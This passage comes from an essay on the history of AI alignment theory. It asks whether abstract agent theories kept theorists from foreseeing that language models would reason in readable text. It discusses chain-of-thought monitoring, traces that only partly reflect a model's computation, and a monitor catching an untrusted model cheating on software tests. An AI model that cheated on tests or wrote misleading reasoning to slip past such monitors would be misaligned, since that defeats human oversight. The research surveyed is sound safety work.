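In one respect, words matter more to a language model than they did to STRIPS, whose readable names were only there to help people. A language model has learned from human text how words go together, and it computes its next step from the words it has written. But STRIPS had fixed rules for how it could use each formula, and no such rules connect a sentence in a trace to the model's next step.

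Traces therefore have the fourth mark, contents that people can read, only in part, because the readable text may not fully show what drives the answer. They are closest to a classical plan on long problems whose steps depend on each other, because today's models have to pass results through tokens that they learned to use from human writing. On a short problem, the model's layers may compute the answer without using the trace. Someone who noticed the useless climb in Shakey's six-step plan had found a mistake in what the robot would do, but someone who finds a mistake in a trace may have to correct it and run the model again to learn whether it affected the answer.

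## Whether abstraction made verbal deliberation harder to foresee

The suspicion that alignment theorists threw something useful away is easier to judge as an argument with numbered steps:

1. Agent foundations replaced explicit planners with abstractions such as expected utility, AIXI and optimization power.
2. Those abstractions leave open what form an agent's thinking takes.
3. Theorists who had kept the planner picture would have expected advanced AI to deliberate in words.
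4. Therefore, the move to abstraction cost the theorists foresight.

The claim that abstract theories of agents replaced planners is about half true. These theories stopped requiring a stored plan and readable contents, but they often kept the search and sometimes the stored goal. AIXI searches, the AI in the dam example looks for proofs, and Hubinger and colleagues included a stored objective in their definition of an optimizer. Readable contents matter most to whether verbal deliberation could be foreseen, and Yudkowsky had already rejected classical AI's readable symbols by 2002. He was still designing a mind in detail then, so abstraction can't explain why he rejected them.

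The abstractions do largely leave the form of thought open, as Yudkowsky himself said. In his second 2021 debate with Ngo, he complained that people recognize consequentialism (choosing actions for their predicted results) only when a mind asks itself in language what would have some consequence. He saw expected utility wherever something gives weight to possible futures when it plans, whether or not it plans in words.

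The argument fails at the third step. The planner picture suggests that a machine will work in steps, but the steps in STRIPS were formulas. To predict English prose, a forecaster also needed to believe that capable machines would learn mostly from human writing and that they couldn't compute very much without writing something down. Neither belief is about planning, so someone who held both could have predicted reasoning traces without considering planners, roughly as Roger did in 2023 by counting layers. A forecaster with only the planner picture would more naturally have predicted a larger version of STRIPS.

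The weaker claim that abstraction drew theorists' attention elsewhere survives this, but it needs evidence about what people actually considered.

### Four claims about visible deliberation

A forecast of visible verbal deliberation combines at least four claims, and a person could get some of them right and miss the others:

- **Steps:** capable systems would work through hard problems step by step.
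- **Language:** they would do so in ordinary language.
- **Readability:** people would be able to follow the text.
- **Partial match:** the text would only partly match the computation behind the answer.

The table shows where the main writers stood. "Left open" means that the work discussed earlier takes no position.

| Writer or project | Steps | Language | Readability | Partial match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
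| Newell and Simon, GPS | Expected | Used formal symbols | Built in | Left open |
| Yudkowsky, 2001–2002 | Expected | Thought it unnecessary | Only with a translator | Expected |
| Omohundro, 2011 | Expected, with moderate resources | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Karnofsky, 2012 | Left open | Expected a report in terms people can follow | Expected | Saw no reason for deception |
| MIRI, Visible Thoughts Project | Tried to train it | Tried to train it | Tried to train it | Readers raised it |
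| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Left open | Doubted that human words were enough | Doubted | Expected |
| Roger, 2023 | Expected | Expected | Expected, with some hidden content | Expected |

Alignment writers were best at foreseeing that an AI's written reasoning would only partly match its actual reasoning. Yudkowsky had worried since 2001 that a readable log might mislead, and Lanham and Roger planned for the same problem before reasoning models existed. They all reached this concern by thinking about particular minds and ways of training them rather than through decision theory. This gives some support to the view that detail helps prediction.

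Agent-foundations theorists made their worst predictions about language, at least before GPT-3. The British mathematician I. J. Good had guessed better than most of them in the early 1960s, long before the field existed. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would have to handle ordinary language very well, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and later learn from it. He also thought it very possible that scientific imagination required natural languages, or something closer to them than to formal ones. His reasons concerned teaching and imagination rather than planning, and he did not describe a machine that writes notes to itself.

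The abstract approach produced at least one good guess about deliberation in steps. In another debate with Yudkowsky in late 2021, Ngo pointed out that it was difficult to give a neural network more computing power while it was answering a question. Yudkowsky replied that this weakness made such designs likely to need better versions, and that somebody would plausibly invent them before scaling alone made general intelligence practical. Developers removed much of the weakness within three years, but mainly by training the same kind of network to write for longer, whereas Yudkowsky had talked about new architectures. His reasoning needed only the idea that a system gains by using extra computing power, so abstraction seems to have helped in this case.

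### Comparing people who abstracted more and less

If abstraction made verbal deliberation harder to foresee, people who theorized less abstractly should have foreseen it better. The nearest thing to a controlled comparison is Yudkowsky's work before and after it became more abstract. In 2002 he asked directly whether an AI would need inner speech, but his detailed theory of thought led him away from the right answer.

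Classical planning is another useful case because its researchers never gave up planners. Their work led to another formal language, PDDL. Improving a planner does not require it to generate explanations in prose.

Of the people who knew the abstractions well, Christiano fits the argument least. He helped write the FairBot paper, which studies agents that search for proofs and is about as abstract as agent foundations gets, yet he also proposed building AI out of questions and answers that people can read. Ngo recalled that Christiano was optimistic about language when Ngo visited OpenAI in summer 2018. Ngo added that he didn't know how far OpenAI's internal work on GPT-2 had got by then, so Christiano may have been reacting to results.

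MIRI's attempt to train visible thoughts is weaker evidence of foresight, because MIRI began it about a year after AI Dungeon players had posted their results with GPT-3. But it shows that people who had spent years studying abstract agents could notice readable reasoning once examples of it existed.

These few people differed in many ways besides how abstractly they thought. Machine-learning researchers, most of whom had no stake in agent foundations, could serve as a larger comparison group.

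### What machine-learning researchers expected

Some of them had built the basic mechanism well before GPT-3. A Stanford AI Lab history of chain-of-thought monitoring traces the idea to Ling and colleagues' 2017 work on algebra and to Camburu and colleagues, who in 2018 proposed models that explain first and predict afterwards. Camburu and colleagues argued that this order would also help oversight, because people have more reason to trust that a correct answer came from the right reasons if the model has to explain first.

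That is close to a modern reasoning trace. The people who built it had a method for particular kinds of problem, and they weren't working from a theory of planners or making a forecast about advanced AI. A researcher could use the method without believing that general intelligence would eventually work this way.

The method turned out to be general, but AI Dungeon players found it before researchers did. Nye and colleagues formalized it as a "scratchpad" in 2021, before Wei and colleagues' work on chain-of-thought prompting. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* treats the development as an enormous stroke of luck. A reader objected that it was the logical next step, because building a chain of reasoning is more powerful than trying to perfect every output. The reader may be right, but that is easier to say in hindsight.

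Even then, safety researchers were slow to see how much the traces would matter. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that people could monitor models better if outputs faithfully represented what the models understood, but they didn't connect this with step-by-step reasoning. Lanham made the connection in 2022. According to Stanford AI Lab, the first working demonstration came in November 2023, when Naihin and colleagues had a monitor read the "thoughts" of AutoGPT, a program that used a language model as an agent. Reading the thoughts helped the monitor catch unsafe code. The next major work on monitoring, by Baker and colleagues, appeared in March 2025.

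The gap of 16 months is surprising, because anyone could already read the traces. A well-known December 2023 paper on how a trusted model might catch an untrusted one cheating on software tests didn't use the untrusted model's reasoning. In September 2024, six days after OpenAI announced o1, a large review found that written reasoning mostly didn't help the models of the time outside mathematics, logic and coding. Stanford AI Lab suggests that researchers didn't think written reasoning was critical to dangerous behaviour until o1 changed their minds, though it cautions that the published record isn't enough to settle this.

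People who worked with language models every day underestimated written reasoning even though they could already see it on their screens. Abstract ideas like AIXI and optimization power can't have caused that. The ordinary difficulty of foreseeing what a new technique will become probably explains their mistake and much of what MIRI missed.

### Few people expected to get intelligence from text

A much better supported explanation is that few theorists expected general ability to come from learning human text. In a comment of 25 September 2021 in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Yudkowsky said that accepting general claims about learning patterns did not commit him to the claim that GPT-like systems could keep going deeper until they generalized as well as people do. Later that autumn he told Ngo that GPT-3 was some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI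 before co-founding Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction of it.

But he remained unconvinced that developers could match human performance simply by enlarging the design to 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, and training it on 10 trillion samples. Systems descended from GPT-3, with the important addition of training by reward, are now the most capable. Someone who doubts that this approach can come close to general intelligence has little reason to ask what a generally intelligent system trained on text would write while thinking. That doubt is enough to explain the missing forecast about language, whether or not the person also favors planners.

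Yudkowsky's account of another mistake comes closer to the claim about attention. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might advance. Yudkowsky's main argument concerned recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so becomes better at improving it further. Deep learning then produced rapid progress in a duller way, as developers put far more computing power into training. He told Ngo that he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject.

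Yudkowsky compared the situation to a company that worries about serving a million users and fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app. The worry may have been sound, but a less interesting problem arose before it could matter. He partly blamed his audience, which was taking Hanson's objections seriously. He had concentrated on answering them and neglected to ask how events might depart from his own view in the other direction.

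Ngo was more critical. He replied that the argument had depended on an unstated premise, that nothing else would come along first and make the abstraction much less relevant. With that premise included, he said, the argument was simply incorrect. Yudkowsky agreed and said the lesson was to state such premises explicitly.

I think this is the best evidence that abstraction had a downside. An elegant idea about self-improvement took up effort that might have gone into studying what large networks could do. But this is evidence about one abstraction and one debate, and nobody on the other side was arguing that AI would write down its thoughts. Hanson's objections would have drawn Yudkowsky's attention in the same direction even if Yudkowsky had pictured the self-improving machine as a planner.

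The published texts may understate what people at MIRI expected. Yudkowsky said he had specific ideas about how to build AGI that went beyond making networks bigger, but he would not describe them because he thought publishing a true theory of AI capabilities would do the world a disservice. MIRI kept its early work on visible thoughts private for a similar reason. People there can't take credit for forecasts that nobody can check, but historians should be careful about assuming that they foresaw only what they published.

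### Whether inscrutability was inevitable

Some predictions went wrong because theorists added assumptions that the abstractions did not require. A discussion on the website LessWrong in August 2025 exposed several of these assumptions. Yudkowsky had complained in a 2022 tweet about trying to align billions of inscrutable numbers, and Byrnes (2025) started the discussion by asking, in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, what the alternative was supposed to be.

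If programmers write every fact like "tires are usually black" into an AI's source code, along with exceptions such as mud, the code will become too long for anyone to understand. Otherwise, they must write an algorithm that learns such facts. That algorithm might be short and clear, but the AI it produces could still be hard to understand, as happened with GPT-3.

Byrnes also doubted that another format would help. A causal diagram with 175 billion unlabelled arrows would be as hard to read as 175 billion numbers. A smaller model wouldn't solve the problem either. An average adult knows about 20,000 words, so a model with 175,000 parameters would have fewer than nine for each word, even if it stored nothing else about the world.

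Readers gave several answers. One compared the problem with computer security, where it is much easier to write a program under restrictions that keep it safe than to prove an arbitrary program safe. Another recalled MIRI's original hope of proving that an AI would keep its goals as it improved itself. The finished machine could then be completely inscrutable, provided the proof was sound. A third imagined separate parts for forming beliefs, choosing actions and scoring outcomes, each of which people could study even if there were billions of beliefs.

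One reader drew out three assumptions behind this older work:

- Developers can separate an AI's way of making decisions from its knowledge of the world, and could connect it to different knowledge.
- People can understand the way it makes decisions, which takes far less space to describe than the knowledge does.
- As AI becomes more powerful, its decisions come closer to an ideal theory that people can also write down.

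The reader concluded that none of these assumptions turned out to be true of language models. A single network holds both knowledge and habits of decision in the same tangled form, and it learns concepts such as "hypothesis" and "cause" from data along with everything else. The evidence doesn't fully support the reader's conclusion about the third assumption, because a network can contain a very messy mechanism and still make increasingly consistent choices.

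The list is also a little unfair as history. In 2001 Yudkowsky had warned readers not to expect a goal to be a single item in memory, and researchers working on mesa-optimizers assumed that they might be unable to find a network's objective. The assumptions are a better description of what many people hoped to build than of what they all expected others to build.

However, these assumptions do help explain why people who made them looked for comprehensibility in the machine's design, in a decision rule short enough to study. In language models, the most readable part is the text they produce, while their design remains obscure. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* expresses the hope that models that work through human language might be easier to understand than other kinds of AI, and says that asking them to think aloud moves more of the relevant computation into words.

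Keeping the explicit planner would not have corrected this mistake. STRIPS is a clear example of separation because programmers could replace its list of facts without changing its theorem prover. AIXI similarly separates its beliefs from its rewards. If the assumption misled people, they could have picked it up from the planner as easily as from the abstraction.

At least one of the theory's abstract theorems about ideal predictors has a consequence for what machines are like inside. Shane Legg, who had been Hutter's student, proved in 2006 that a program able to learn to predict complex sequences must itself be complex. One reader in the discussion took this to mean that better AI would inevitably become harder to interpret. That doesn't quite follow, since a complex system can have parts or outputs that people understand, such as reasoning traces.

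The blogger 1a3orn had earlier taken a similar line to Byrnes in the 2023 essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, arguing that the inscrutability had almost nothing to do with deep learning and that a better alternative was probably impossible. A reply objected that people who study the insides of networks are trying to translate them into more abstract, formal descriptions. If they can succeed, a clear high-level description exists, and it was reasonable to wish that developers had started from it. I think this reply shows that the wish was coherent, but not that anybody knew how to fulfil it, because researchers may be able to extract a description from a finished network that nobody could have written beforehand.

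### Novel prediction and later accommodation

One can always explain in hindsight why reasoning traces had to appear. Philosophers of science have long argued about how much such explanations are worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) uses "accommodation" to mean building or adjusting a theory to fit a fact already known.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher shows why this might matter. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another predicts all 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 prove correct. Both predict heads on the last toss, but most people would trust the second person far more. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so the second person probably has some method, whereas anyone can copy down results they have seen.

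The philosopher Imre Lakatos applied the idea to whole research programmes. On his account, a programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters won't give up, surrounded by a protective belt of extra assumptions that they adjust when observations don't fit. He considered such adjustments legitimate. He called a programme progressive if the adjusted theories predict new facts that rival theories don't and some of these predictions come true, and degenerating if its supporters only explain surprises after the event.

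The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives Lakatos's favourite examples. Edmond Halley used Newton's physics to calculate correctly when and where a comet would return. Marxists, Lakatos complained, had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialized society, and came up with an explanation when it happened in Russia. He also held that a degenerating programme can recover.

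A fact can count as novel even if it was already known. Einstein's theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, but on the usual telling he had not used it to construct the theory. *State of the field* recounts that philosophers therefore moved from asking when people learned a fact to asking whether the theorist had used it. Others deny that either question matters. John Maynard Keynes thought timing adds nothing by itself, and that predictions look impressive because people who make them usually have some other good reason for their theory.

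In 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky for successful predictions that people had made with expected utility theory. Yudkowsky answered that few of its predictions sounded new, because people usually knew them already from common sense. For instance, the theory implies that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them making it. He compared it with evolutionary psychology, which correctly implies that people enjoy sex, but which nobody credits for this because everybody already knew it.

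Ngo accepted that fitting known facts is evidence. But he worried that people easily overrate a beautiful theory when it fits facts they have already seen, and he saw advance predictions as the main protection against this. Yudkowsky said he would love to have a theory that made such detailed predictions, but he did not have one and had to reason from the examples available for general intelligence, which were natural selection and human beings.

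When pressed, he made one advance prediction, that a large network trained until it solves many new kinds of problem will tend to give weights to outcomes and to possible futures, multiply them roughly as expected utility requires, and use the results to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. This prediction doesn't mention words, though it is more specific than the claim that every system fits some utility function, because researchers can check how a model divides its resources as the odds change.

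A reader of the debate tried to show that the theory could make surprising predictions in biology. Bacteria often have one pathway that turns substance A into substance B and another that turns B back into A. Running both at once would waste energy, so a well-adapted cell should suppress one of them. Utility theory extends this to large networks of reactions, where it should be possible to assign every substance a value so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

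If a cell runs such a reaction anyway, the reader expected biologists to discover a useful function they had overlooked. Another reader complained that this made the theory impossible to refute. The first answered that the fallback was also a prediction, and that finding no hidden function would count seriously against the theory. Lakatos would not have objected to the fallback itself, but he would have wanted to know how often it led biologists to something new.

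By the same standard, agent foundations gets no credit for predicting reasoning traces. Its supporters can now say that a limited agent benefits from saving intermediate results, and that a model trained on text will naturally save them as text. This is a good explanation, but it accommodates reasoning traces after the fact, and the part about text comes from machine learning. Hubinger and colleagues came closest to a novel prediction in 2019, with ideas about saved intermediate results and human training data that they had not based on reasoning traces. But they predicted that search would happen inside the network, whereas the search people can read happens outside it.

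The case against the theorists has the same weakness. People who say the planner picture gave reason to expect readable deliberation are saying so after reading the traces. If the picture did give reason to expect it, one of the many researchers who kept working on planners should have used it to predict machines that deliberate in English, but none of the writers compared here did.

### Whether the theory describes only the limit

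Defenders of agent foundations also reply that its theories describe what agents approach as they become extremely capable. On this view, today's language models are far from that limit, so it is irrelevant that they write things down. Soares and Fallenstein could have made the same argument about Shannon's perfect chess player, which doesn't need the shortcuts that real chess programs use.

A theory of limits can be very useful even if it doesn't predict mechanisms. In thermodynamics, the Carnot engine sets the maximum efficiency of any heat engine, and an engineer can rely on that maximum without knowing whether the engine has pistons or turbines. Yudkowsky claimed less certainty for his own views than thermodynamics allows. He told Ngo that if the matter had been one of thermodynamics, he would have said that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and the debate would have been over.

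Engineers can measure a real engine's efficiency and see how far it falls below Carnot's maximum. A defender of agent foundations likewise needs to be able to say which property will increase as systems become more capable.

Reasoning traces are a poor test of this. If traces become unreadable as models improve, as OpenAI warns they may, a defender might say that readable thought was a stage on the way to the limit. But training pressure or a change of architecture could also make traces unreadable in a system that was no closer to maximizing anything. Nor would readable traces in systems far more capable than people refute the defence, because an expected-utility maximizer can reason in English.

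Choices are a better test. Suppose researchers give three generations of models the same 100 sets of gambles, and count how often each model's choices break the conditions for expected utility. If the count fell with each generation, say from 30 to 18 to 9, that would support the idea that capability brings models closer to the limit. A rising count would be evidence against it, particularly if the later models did better at everything else. The researchers would have to decide in advance what to treat as an outcome, because otherwise someone could explain away any set of choices, as in Bales's fruit example.

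The defence also depends on how far away the limit is. One view within the field is that models like AIXI become relevant again only when agents can plan in the real world as precisely as the chess program Stockfish plans on a board. Below that level, an agent does better to combine rough rules of thumb that don't fit into a single framework, so that one part of it can reject a clever plan from another part. On this view, even a system well beyond human ability might not look much like the ideal.

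Someone who puts the limit that far off can consistently say that reasoning traces don't count against the theory. But they then need further premises to say anything about the machines that come before the limit, including how those machines learn, how much they can compute before they must write something down, and whose language they write in.
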